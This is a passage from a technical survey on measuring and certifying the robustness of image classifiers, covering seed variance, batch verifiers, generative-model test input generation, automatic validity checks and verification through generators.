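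*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same link between lead and risk but keeps random sampling. Its algorithm draws independent images from a generator and tries random changes around each to measure how the lead varies. For some of the images, it also estimates more thoroughly the chance that a change breaks robustness, then fits a straight line relating the lead to that risk. It uses the line to predict the risk for all the images. The result is a statistical estimate and does not prove robustness in any ball, despite the word "certifying" in the title.

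### Checking similar balls together

Larger samples give better estimates, but complete proofs are slow. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built a verifier, BaVerLy, that handles several balls in one proof.

Merging the balls in pixel space works badly, because even the closest MNIST test images are far apart compared with a typical radius. In a test with a ten-hour limit, the verifier proved at most two of 100 balls robust. Images with the same label are more similar in a network's later layers than in pixel space. BaVerLy therefore computes bounds for each ball separately up to some middle layer and combines the balls from there on. If the combined proof succeeds, every ball in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one ball as possibly not robust, BaVerLy checks that ball alone, and the rest continue as a group.

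BaVerLy groups images that have the same label and switch on nearly the same ReLUs. As it runs, it tries different group sizes and favours those that settle the most balls per minute. Large groups make the combined bounds looser, so most experiments limited groups to four or eight balls.

BaVerLy was compared with MIPVerify, the complete verifier it builds on, which checked one ball at a time. The tests used four MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network, with between 500 and 7,144 ReLUs. On sets of 100 images of the same class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average and 4.1 times as fast at best, cutting the time from 24 hours to 6. On the first 100 test images, which mix all the classes, it was between 1.4 and 2.6 times as fast.

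If a laboratory used a speed-up of 2.3 to check 230 images instead of 100, the margin of error on a score of 69% would shrink from about 9 points to about 6. The speed-up does little to help measure very low failure rates, which can require millions of images. On the MNIST network with the largest gain on mixed images, MIPVerify took 32 hours per 100 images and BaVerLy took 12. At those speeds, checking three million images on one such machine would take about 109 years with MIPVerify and 41 with BaVerLy.

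### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A score also depends on the seed used to train the network. The seed is a number that fixes the random starting weights and the random order of the training images. The ten MNIST networks that Le and Cao trained differed only in their seed. They also trained ten networks to sort photographs of the surface of Mars into frost and no frost. They stopped training each network once it reached a test accuracy of 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars, so that the networks in each group were about equally accurate. The table shows how many of 100 test images α,β-CROWN proved robust.

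| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Average number proved, out of 100 | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Their number of proofs varied about 500 times as much at $\epsilon = 0.007$, and the gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points.

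Le and Cao compared this spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The spread on MNIST exceeds all these improvements. The evidence from Mars is weaker, because the standard deviation of 11.8 occurs at only one of the six radii they tried. At the other five it lies between 4.9 and 6.3, which exceeds the largest improvement in five or six of the 11 papers.

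It is also unclear how well the result applies to those papers. Le and Cao trained small networks in the ordinary way and tested them at radii where the average score was falling steeply, so small differences between networks could change the count a lot. Results might vary less for methods that train a network to be provable, and the developers of those methods often test on many more images. Still, the experiment shows that nobody can assume the variation is small.

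This variation is a serious problem when a comparison uses only one trained network per method. If a method's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds, the difference between the scores of two of its networks has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. A new method that beats an old one by 5 points, with one network each, may therefore be no better. Averaging over ten networks per method would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.7 points.

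A developer might train several networks and keep the one with the best score. To see whether that score carries over to new images, Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared each network's two scores. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%, so a network that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. On the Mars images, it was as low as 31.1%, and they conclude that a network with a lucky seed can't be relied on to keep scoring best on new images.

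Chance may explain much of the Mars result. At $\epsilon = 0.0006$, even if all ten networks had the same true share of 62%, their counts could vary with a standard deviation of up to 4.9, close to the 5.9 that Le and Cao measured. The Mars networks may therefore differ little in robustness, and if so, their ranking on 50 images is mostly noise. On MNIST, chance would account for at most 5 of the 28.9 points, so the differences between those networks are real.

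Choosing the best seed is legitimate if the developer measures the chosen network again on images not used to choose it. The second score is a fair estimate for that one network, but it doesn't measure how good the training method is on average.

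## How are samples made with generative models, and are they valid?

Supporting a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million images, far more than a test set holds, but a generative model can make that many. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports that one such model took 0.7 milliseconds per digit, so three million would take 35 minutes. The images can also come with labels, because the tester can ask the model for a particular digit, such as a 7. A score on generated images applies to real ones only if the generated images are recognisable, show the class the tester asked for, and vary as real images do. Researchers have asked people to judge recognisability and labels, but nobody has a good way to measure whether the images vary as real ones do.

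### From random numbers to images

A generative model contains a network $G$, the generator, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The tester usually draws each number in $z$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The set of possible lists is called the latent space. The common designs differ mainly in how they train $G$.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains two networks together. The encoder takes a training image and returns a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each latent number. The training program draws latent numbers from these distributions, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training lowers the rebuilding error plus a penalty,

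$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right),$$

which is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. The penalty keeps the encoder's output close to the distribution that the tester will later draw from, so the decoder also gives sensible pictures for random numbers. After training, the decoder serves as $G$. VAE pictures tend to be blurry. When several images fit the same latent numbers, a decoder that minimises the rebuilding error returns something close to their average.

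A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator competes with a discriminator, a network that outputs the probability $D(x)$ that an image $x$ is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise, and the generator to lower, the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\ln D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\ln\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $x$ ranges over real images. GAN images are often sharper than a VAE's, but training can be unstable. It can also end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image and leaves out the rest. A conditional GAN takes the desired class as an extra input.

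Developers build a diffusion model by adding random noise to training images over many steps, until only noise remains, and training a network to predict the noise added at each step. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, so the starting noise serves as $z$. Maryam and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image and follows a text prompt that names the class. Its $z$ has 16,384 numbers, more than 20 times as many as an MNIST digit has pixels, because Stable Diffusion was designed for much larger images. The repeated steps make generation slow, at 961 milliseconds for one digit.

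### Feeding generated images to the classifier

Fijalkow and Gupta connect the generator's output to the classifier's input, which gives a single network that takes latent numbers and returns a label. They use a separate generator $G_c$ for each class $c$, so the tester knows which label every image should get. A classifier $f$ is $\delta$-correct if, for every class $c$,

$$\Pr_{z}\bigl[f(G_c(z)) = c\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

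With $\delta = 0.05$, the classifier has to label at least 95% of the generated 7s as 7, and likewise for every other digit. Unlike "right on every picture of a 7", this requirement is precise, because the generators define which images count and how often each occurs. A tester can estimate the probability of a correct label by generating images and counting how many the classifier gets right, as with a test set.

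This was tried on MNIST with two kinds of GAN. The simple GAN was trained on the standard training set, which has about 6,000 images of each digit. The augmented GAN was trained on 24,000 images of each digit, including rotated, sheared and shifted copies. The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Simple GAN | Augmented GAN | MNIST test set |
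|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training set | 98.89 | 92.82 | 99.79 |
| Medium, standard training set | 99.15 | 93.16 | 99.76 |
| Large, standard training set | 99.38 | 93.80 | 99.80 |
| Small, augmented training set | 97.84 | 95.20 | 99.90 |
| Medium, augmented training set | 99.11 | 96.53 | 99.86 |
| Large, augmented training set | 99.25 | 97.66 | 99.84 |
| Madry and co-authors, trained on adversarial examples | 98.87 | 93.17 | 99.60 |
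| Papernot and co-authors, trained to copy another network's confidence | 99.64 | 94.78 | 99.17 |

All eight classifiers score above 99% on the test set, and the scores of the six ordinary ones span only 0.14 points. On samples from the augmented GAN, the scores of those six span nearly five points. The test set therefore does not show differences in how well the classifiers handle tilted and shifted digits.

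Some of the classifiers' errors may come from the generator producing illegible digits. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96 and rated 89 as clearly identifiable or better. They conclude that a classifier should get at least 89% right, and 96% to match people. With only 100 images, the true share that people cannot identify could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The classifiers' error rates on the augmented GAN, 2.3% to 7.2%, fall inside that range, so the scores alone do not prove that any classifier misread a legible digit. Differences between classifiers are more informative because all of them were tested on the same generator. The small standard network mislabelled at least 4.8% of the images to which the large augmented network gave the intended label.

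Fijalkow and Gupta also suggest that the two networks trained for robustness learned to handle natural changes such as rotation without training on them. Their figures support this only weakly. The network of Madry and co-authors scored 93.17% on the augmented GAN, no better than the networks with ordinary training on the same data, and the other robust network scored one point higher than the best of those ordinary networks.

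### Robustness in latent space

Their second definition adds a region around each sample. A classifier is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-robust if, for every class $c$,

$$\Pr_{z}\Bigl[\,f(G_c(z')) = c \;\text{ for every } z' \text{ with } \|z' - z\| \le \epsilon\,\Bigr] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the change in the latent numbers but doesn't directly limit the change in the pixels. A small step in latent space might tilt a 7 or thicken its stroke, which changes some pixels by far more than 0.1. The same region contains almost no images of a 7 with random speckle, because the generator hardly ever produces speckle. A classifier can therefore pass this test and fail on pixel noise, or the reverse.

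The definition relies on nearby latent numbers giving similar images. Fijalkow and Gupta support this with a random walk from the latent numbers of an 8, which produced a series of gradually changing 8s, but they claim only that similar numbers often give similar images. The size of the change for a given $\epsilon$ also depends on the generator. Two generators could produce the same digits equally often but arrange them differently in latent space, so that a step of 0.1 slightly tilts the digit in one and visibly thickens it in the other. Comparing values of $\epsilon$ across generators therefore makes little sense.

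Estimating the probability in this definition would take tens of thousands of local checks, each proving that one latent ball contains no failure. In 2019, one check on a medium-sized network took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. For one classifier, 10,000 checks would take three and a half days at 30 seconds each, or three weeks at three minutes each. Fijalkow and Gupta judged that they could do this for one classifier with great effort but could not compare several. Proving robustness through a generator also means analysing the generator together with the classifier, and their generator adds 2,576 hidden units.

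They searched for failures instead. Their "realistic adversarial example" is a generated image for which another image, made from latent numbers within $\epsilon$ of its own, gets a different label. One search starts from the latent numbers of an 8 and takes 16 steps. Each step tries ten random changes and keeps the one that most raises the classifier's score for 3. The other search follows the gradient through both the generator and the classifier. Both found examples in less than a minute, including some against the network of Madry and co-authors. These examples disprove robustness at those samples but don't give an estimate of $\delta$, which would require knowing how many samples have such a neighbour.

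### Searching latent space for misclassified images

Software engineers have developed this kind of search into test input generators, programs that produce images a classifier gets wrong. Maryam and colleagues used one search procedure with all three kinds of model so that they could compare them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a starting list of latent numbers and generate its image. For a VAE, obtain the list by encoding a real test image. Continue only if the classifier labels the image correctly.
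2. Make 25 altered copies of the list by adding random noise to every number.
3. Generate all 25 images. For each, subtract the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong label from its confidence in the right one. If the result is negative for any image, stop and return that image.
4. Keep the ten lists with the lowest results. If the best result has not changed since the last round, double the size of the noise.
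5. Build 15 new lists, each joining the first part of one kept list to the rest of another and adding noise. Force every number back into the range seen for that model, and return to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

They ran the search from up to 100 starting images for each model on five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. They paid 364 people to say what the returned images showed, and two people judged each image. An image counted as valid only if both agreed that it belonged to the task's subject matter. For the larger of two noise sizes, the table lists how many misclassified images the search found, how many of those people judged valid, and how many of the valid ones still showed the original class.

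| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The search almost always found a misclassified image, but people confirmed only about a third of these (363 of 1,104) as real mistakes by the classifier. In the other cases, the image was unrecognisable, the two judges disagreed, or the image had turned into something else.

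The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits. On CIFAR-10 it produced 37 confirmed mistakes to the GAN's 5, about seven times as many, although the text of the paper reports up to 32 times as many. Part of this lead may come from training data, since the VAEs and GANs learned from the classifier's own training set, while Stable Diffusion was trained on a much larger collection before Maryam and colleagues adapted it to each task. The diffusion model was also far slower. On CIFAR-10 its search took about 14 rounds of 25 images at 1.9 seconds per image, or about 11 minutes per misclassified image if the images are generated one at a time. The GAN needed about 26 rounds but took only about a second.

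Three works from 2026 develop the approach. One of them, *GIFTbench* (Riccio, 2026), describes a tool that offers VAE, GAN and diffusion models with a genetic search of this kind, through an interface that requires little programming.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study a setting called truncation, which pulls each latent list $w$ towards the average list $\bar w$:

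$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1.$$

A lower $\psi$ gives more typical and less varied images. For each setting, two people judged whether 25 images that changed the classifier's label were still valid examples of their original class. On MNIST, 11 of the 25 were valid without truncation, 20 at $\psi = 0.6$, and 17 at $\psi = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, the count rose from 13 without truncation to 17 at $\psi = 0.6$. With so few images, chance could explain the CIFAR-10 gain and the MNIST difference between $\psi = 0.6$ and $\psi = 0.5$. An adaptive version lowers $\psi$ only as far as necessary for each starting image. On MNIST, it gave 15 valid images from 161 starting lists, compared with 11 from 504 without truncation.

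*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random search with gradients. The method, HyNeA, attaches a small trainable copy of part of a diffusion model to the original and keeps the original's weights fixed. It generates an image, runs the classifier, and adjusts the copy over up to 2,500 steps to move the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. A second term in the loss keeps the pixels close to the first image. Weissl and colleagues report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than two earlier tools, one of them GIFTbench, at a similar running time, and say that human judges rated the images up to 90% more realistic. These are relative gains across several tasks, from ten test images per class for each tool. The loss keeps the image similar but doesn't check that it still shows the same object, so this method also needs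 people to confirm the labels.

As with the images chosen for a small lead, the success rates of these searches do not apply to ordinary images.

### Can a program tell valid images from invalid ones?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. Validity differs from realism. For an animal classifier, a heavily edited picture of a dog may look unreal and still be valid, while a photograph of a car is invalid. Because human judges are slow, researchers have tried to automate the validity check.

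Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a generative model to check whether test images are valid. They trained a VAE on the classifier's training images and measured how well it could reconstruct each test image. Images unlike the training data usually have larger reconstruction errors. They set the threshold for validity where it best separated the real dataset from an unrelated one, which for MNIST was a set of clothing pictures.

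They applied the judge to images from three earlier test tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which alter images without a generative model. On average it rejected 42% of the images, and it rejected every image from DeepConcolic. For DeepXplore, the share of invalid images depended on the kind of change. On MNIST, covering part of the digit with a small patch made more than 90% of the images invalid, while changing random squares made less than 1% invalid.

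Invalid images can also make a test set look more thorough than it is. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that respond above a threshold to at least one test image. Dola and colleagues measured it on a small digit network with 52 units, using images generated by DeepXplore. The first 100 valid images covered 36 units (69.2%), and adding the first 100 invalid ones raised this to 42 (80.8%). Across all their comparisons, invalid images covered at least as much as valid ones 72% of the time. A tester who keeps every image that raises coverage may therefore collect unrecognisable ones. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

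The 42% figure depends on which model is used to check the images. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's MNIST images for three of the digit networks and less than 1% for the fourth. Dola and colleagues also tried PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, which rejected every one of these images. When they added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search, it produced 5.6 times as many valid images for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. But the same VAE was also used to judge which images were valid, so this gain does not show that people would find more of them recognisable.

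Riccio and Tonella compared automatic validity checks with human judgment. They used five tools to generate images for MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet, and 220 people judged whether the images were valid, with two people per image. One automatic check was the VAE method of Dola and colleagues. The other was SelfOracle, which also uses a VAE but sets its acceptance threshold from the training images alone. The automatic checks accepted 84% of the images on average and agreed with the human judgments 78% of the time.

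The automatic judges' 78% agreement with people is lower than a program would get by accepting every image, since people accepted about 88% of the images, averaged in the same way. The automatic judges rejected some images that people accepted and accepted some that people did not. On DLFuzz's MNIST images, the method of Dola and colleagues accepted 37% and people accepted all of them, which suggests that the earlier figure of 42% was too high. On ImageNet, both automatic judges accepted every image, including images from the tool Sinvad that people often could not make sense of. The human judges agreed on only half of the Sinvad images and called 60% of that half valid. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on so many photographs can rebuild the fine detail of nearly any picture, even when the picture as a whole shows nothing.

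SelfOracle's correct rejections are also weak evidence that it can detect invalid images. All 29 were of images from one tool, DeepJanus, which redraws house numbers in black and white. SelfOracle rejected 75 of DeepJanus's 76 images, but people recognised a house number in 46 of those 75. It apparently responded to the unfamiliar style, which is a poor guide to whether a person can read the number.

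### Images that change class

A generated image can be recognisable but no longer match the label of the image it started from. Sinvad starts from an image of a 5 and changes one latent value at a time. For SVHN, people judged 90% of its images to be valid house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. In one case the picture had become a 1, so the classifier was right not to call it a 5. DLFuzz, which slightly changes the pixels, kept the label in 99% of its valid MNIST images but only half of its valid SVHN images.

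A generator can draw the wrong class even when it is told which class to draw. Maryam and colleagues gave their GANs the class as an input, but fewer than a quarter of the valid CIFAR-10 images kept it. Wrong labels are also more common among images found by a search than in a random sample. If a generator draws the wrong object once in a hundred images, a random sample contains about 1% wrong labels. A search for images that the classifier labels differently will collect those errors, because a good classifier disagrees with the requested label on exactly those images.

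The same fault affects robustness checks in latent space. If the ball around a generated 5 includes an image that a person would read as a 1, the definition of robustness requires the classifier to call the 1 a 5. A classifier that labels both images correctly then fails the check, and any classifier proved robust on that ball mislabels the 1.

### When a score on generated images carries over to real ones

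Let $s$ be the share of generated images that a classifier labels as intended, and $r$ the share of real images that it labels correctly. If $Q$ is the distribution of generated images with their intended labels and $P$ that of real images with their true labels, then

$$|r - s| \le \max_A \,\bigl|P(A) - Q(A)\bigr|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of labelled images. The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest disagreement between the two distributions about how common any set of labelled images is. Drawing more images gives a more precise value of $s$ but leaves this distance unchanged. Nobody can compute it for photographs, since that would require knowing $P$, so the size of the gap has to come from knowledge of how generators go wrong.

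### Models that rate foreign images as likely

VAEs and PixelCNN++ can estimate an image's density, which measures how likely the image is under the model. Rejecting low-density images can fail badly as a way to remove invalid ones. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and his co-authors showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

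A generative model can assign a higher density to an atypical image than to the images it normally produces. Suppose that a model treats the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image as independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is highest at the uniform grey image where every value is 0. But nearly all of its samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from that image, and their density is lower by a factor of around $e^{1536}$. A filter that keeps the images with the highest density would therefore select the grey image over everything the model normally produces. Other smooth images with little variation, such as pictures of house numbers, can also have high densities for a similar reason.

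One remedy is to test whether an image's density is typical, rejecting values that are too high or too low. Nalisnick and others proposed such a test in 2019 for batches of images, whose average density is more stable than the density of a single image. The same year, Jie Ren and co-authors proposed dividing the model's density by that of a second model, which is trained on noisy copies of the images and mostly captures the background. Using density alone, a model trained on pictures of clothing ranked a random clothing image above a random handwritten digit only 9% of the time, and the ratio raised this to 99%. The method may still fail on other pairs of datasets, since there are endless kinds of images unlike the training data.

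Dola and colleagues avoided the fault by using only MNIST and SVHN, on which the models did not show it. The fault matters mostly for filtering, because a tester who draws images from a generator without ranking them by density will rarely see the grey square.

### Missing cases and bridges between classes

A generator may leave out a kind of image. Suppose that 3% of real 7s have a bar across the stem and the classifier misreads all of them. If the generator never draws the bar, the estimated error on 7s misses these failures, and a million more images only make the tester more confident in the wrong estimate. Mode collapse and truncation can both cause this. Suppose the bar appeared only when one normally distributed latent number exceeded 2, so that 2.3% of the generated 7s had it. Truncation to $\psi = 0.6$ can make more of the images valid, but it multiplies the latent number by 0.6.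 The number would then have to exceed 3.33 before truncation, and only 0.04% of the 7s would have the bar, which makes it about 50 times rarer.

Comparing generated images with real ones can reveal cases the generator misses. In 2019, Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and co-authors proposed measuring a generator's recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones in the feature space of another network. Low recall suggests that the generator omits some kinds of real images, but the measure cannot reveal cases that are also missing from the real images used for comparison.

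The opposite fault is to produce invalid images, such as the shapes between 3s and 8s that a single continuous generator has to draw. How often they appear depends on how steep the generator is. Suppose that the nearest 3 and 8 are a distance $d$ apart and that $G(z)$ moves by at most $L$ per unit change in $z$. The stretch of latent space between them is then at least $d/L$ wide. With $d = 6$, $L = 60$ and a single latent number, that is at least 0.1, and a stretch 0.1 wide around 0 holds about 4% of the samples.

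A steeper generator draws fewer of these shapes, but it does not help with robustness in latent space. Suppose a classifier divides the samples equally between 3 and 8. With one latent number and the boundary at 0, the ball around every sample within $\epsilon$ of 0 contains both labels. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 8% of samples. A known result about the normal distribution shows that no other equal split has a smaller share of samples this close to the boundary, in any number of dimensions. Even a perfect classifier would therefore fail the latent check at this $\epsilon$ on at least 8% of samples from a single generator of two equally common classes.

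In 2020, Uyeong Jang, Susmit Jha and Somesh Jha argued that a generator has to match the topology of the data, meaning how many separate pieces the images form. They studied defences that replace a suspicious image with the closest one a generator can draw. If the generator also draws images that lie between two classes, the replacement can be one of those or belong to the wrong class. They propose building the classes into the latent distribution, for example with a separate cluster for each.

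Fijalkow and Gupta's definitions already follow this advice by using one generator per class, which removes the bridge between 3s and 8s and, with it, the 8% limit. Bridges may remain inside a class, such as between a 4 with an open top and a 4 with a closed one, but they are harmless as long as the shapes in between still read as 4. However, each generator learns from fewer images, which is why the per-class models of Brown and colleagues did so poorly on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

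### Generators that share the classifier's gaps

Testers often train the generator on the same images as the classifier, as Maryam and colleagues did with their VAEs and GANs to make the comparison fair. If the training set contains no crossed 7s, the classifier may never learn to recognize them and the generator will probably never produce them. The test then omits the images the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

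Fijalkow and Gupta tested how much the choice of training images matters. They split EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits, into two halves of about 17,000 images per digit, trained a GAN on each half, and scored several classifiers with both. The scores were nearly the same. They conclude that the result does not depend dramatically on the generator as long as it is good and well trained. But both halves came from EMNIST, so they share whatever it lacks. Their own table shows a much larger effect when the data differ in kind. Moving from the simple GAN to the augmented one lowered the standard networks' scores by 5.6 to 6.1 points, while the best and worst of those networks differed by at most one point on either GAN.

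Augmentation can give the generator images that the classifier never saw, but it adds only the changes that the tester thought of, such as rotation. Another option is a model trained on a much broader collection, such as Stable Diffusion, and that breadth may be one reason why it found more confirmed mistakes on photographs. That collection also has gaps, which few testers could identify.

Testing on real images from the place of use remains the most direct check. The network trained on German traffic signs did about eight points worse on Belgian ones. A generator trained on the same German signs would produce German-looking signs, so testing on even millions of them would reveal little of the drop. Testing on a random sample of 300 real Belgian signs would measure the lower score to within about four points.

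## Can a proof cover realistic changes to an image instead of pixel noise?

A proof can cover realistic changes if a few numbers control the change and the verifier works with those numbers instead of the pixels. For a simple change such as brightness, a formula turns the numbers into an image. Nobody has a formula for a turned head or snow on a road sign, so researchers use a trained generator, and the proof covers the images it produces.

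### Changes with a formula

A brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, a contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same number, and a hue change rotates every colour's hue by the same angle. Each of these changes has a single parameter, whereas pixel noise can change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image independently.

The two-pixel network from the comparison of attacks and verifiers shows how much this helps. Brightening the sample $(1, 0)$ by $t$ gives the image $(1+t,\, t)$. The two ReLUs then receive $1 + 2t$ and exactly 1, because $t$ cancels in the difference. For $t$ between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, interval bounds put $h_1$ between 0.4 and 1.6 and $h_2$ at 1, so

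$$m \ge 0.4 - 1 + 1 = 0.4.$$

The classifier is therefore robust to these brightness changes, although interval bounds returned "unknown" for the full ball of radius 0.3. This improvement depends on using $t$ as the verifier's input. If the verifier first converted the change into a separate range for each pixel, it would be checking the full ball again.

Rotation also has one parameter, the angle, but pixel values do not change linearly with it. As a stroke turns, a pixel can go from black to white and back to black. Giving each pixel its own separate range therefore allows many images that no rotation produces. If a thin white bar turns by up to 30° either way, every pixel away from the centre is black at some angle, so the ranges also allow an image in which the outer parts of the bar are missing.

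Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, describe how an earlier tool, DeepG, reduces the error in approximating the set of rotated images. DeepG divides the range of angles into small parts and samples some angles in each. From the samples, it estimates linear limits on each pixel as a function of the angle. It then widens the limits, based on the fastest rate at which a pixel can change, until they hold for every angle. The limits still allow some images that are not rotations.

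Wide ranges, like large balls, are hard to verify even with one parameter, so verifiers prove them in steps. A step that is too wide fails, while very narrow steps waste time. VeeP, a tool from Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022), uses the results of earlier steps to choose the width of the next. It estimates how quickly the proof advances at each width and how fast the correct label's guaranteed lead shrinks as steps widen. An existing verifier then proves each step.

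Tests of VeeP covered changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, using networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP proved on average 96% of the largest range that could be certified, and took 29 minutes. Existing ways of choosing the steps proved 73% and took 58 minutes.

### A generator in front of the classifier

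The same approach works for changes without a formula if a generator supplies the images. It takes four steps:

1. Train a generator $G$ on images that show the change.
2. Connect its output to the input of the classifier $f$, as Fijalkow and Gupta did.
3. Choose a region $Z$ of latent space, such as a box or a line segment.
4. Ask an ordinary verifier to prove that the joined network gives the right label $c$ throughout the region:

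$$f(G(z)) = c \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

The main advantage is having few inputs. With two latent inputs, a verifier can split each range into ten parts and check 100 small boxes. Splitting each of 784 pixel ranges into just two parts would give $2^{784}$ boxes.

The disadvantage is that the verifier has to follow the region through the generator's layers before it reaches the classifier, and its bounds loosen at every layer. The generator can also be larger than the classifier. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) attached a generator with 74,128 units to a face classifier with 24,676.

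Most image generators also end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, while many verifiers accept only ReLUs. One solution is to replace the sigmoid with a straight ramp built from two ReLUs. The replacement doesn't make a proof unsound, because the verifier analyses the altered generator, but it changes the images that the generator produces.

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction to check rules about a network's outputs on all the images a generator can produce. Its method, DFV, uses a VAE decoder or a GAN as the generator and lets each latent number range from $-c$ to $c$. The paper tests DFV with 20 rules on a small Fashion-MNIST classifier. One rule requires the score for "sandal" to be higher than that for "shirt" whenever the network answers "sneaker".

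The experiments used four attacks and three verifiers, each run five times per rule. Without the decoder, the PGD attack found violations in 85 of 100 runs, but the images looked like random noise. With the decoder, it found violations in 71, and many of the images resembled boots, trousers or sandals. A larger VAE also reconstructed the images found with the decoder much better, with a median similarity above 0.6, compared with below 0.1 for those found without it. This is only rough evidence that the images are valid, since VAE scores often differ from people's judgements about which images are recognisable.

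One verifier, nnenum, proved the rule in 25 of its 100 runs with the decoder attached. No verifier had proved any of the rules on the classifier alone, so restricting the inputs can make a property provable. However, Toledo and colleagues had to make the decoder small enough for every verifier to handle, so it had only two latent numbers and 24 hidden units and can generate images of only a narrow range of clothes.

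The verifiers did not scale to a much larger network that steers a drone from camera images, so Toledo and colleagues tested that network with PGD alone. PGD found violations of all ten rules on unrestricted inputs, of six when a VAE generated the inputs, and of two when a GAN did. The network and rules were the same each time, so these results depend heavily on the choice of generator.

The size of the latent box matters as well. For one Fashion-MNIST decoder, the number of violations rose from 25 to 95 out of a possible 100 as $c$ increased from 0.25 to 1.25. If the $d$ latent numbers are independent and normally distributed, the share of the generator's output that comes from inside the box is

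$$\bigl(\Phi(c) - \Phi(-c)\bigr)^d,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $c = 3$ this is 99.5% for two latent numbers, 76% for 100 and only 25% for 512, the number in the drone generators. Toledo and colleagues state that $c = 5$ covers 99.99994% of the distribution, which is correct for a single latent number. For 512 it covers 99.97%.

### Following a line through the network

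If the region is a line segment, a verifier can sometimes follow it exactly. Suppose a one-number generator moves ink from the first pixel of the two-pixel image to the second:

$$G(z) = (1 - z,\; z), \qquad 0 \le z \le 1.$$

The pixels sum to 1, so $h_1 = 1$. Their difference is $1 - 2z$, so $h_2$ falls from 1 to 0 at $z = 0.5$ and stays there. The margin $m = 2 - h_2$ therefore rises from 1 to 2 over the first half of the segment and stays at 2 over the second. The margin is linear on each half, so its lowest value there is at an endpoint, and checking $z = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$ proves robustness for the whole movement. A robustness proof over an L-infinity ball around the start could not cover this movement, because the final image $(0, 1)$ is at distance 1 and the ball of radius 0.6 already contains an adversarial example.

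Larger networks bend the segment in many more places. A straight piece can cross each ReLU's switching point at most once, so a layer of $N$ ReLUs cuts it into at most $N+1$ pieces, and $L$ such layers cut the original segment into at most $(N+1)^L$. This is far fewer than the $2^{NL}$ combinations of ReLU states possible in principle, but it can still be too many to store.

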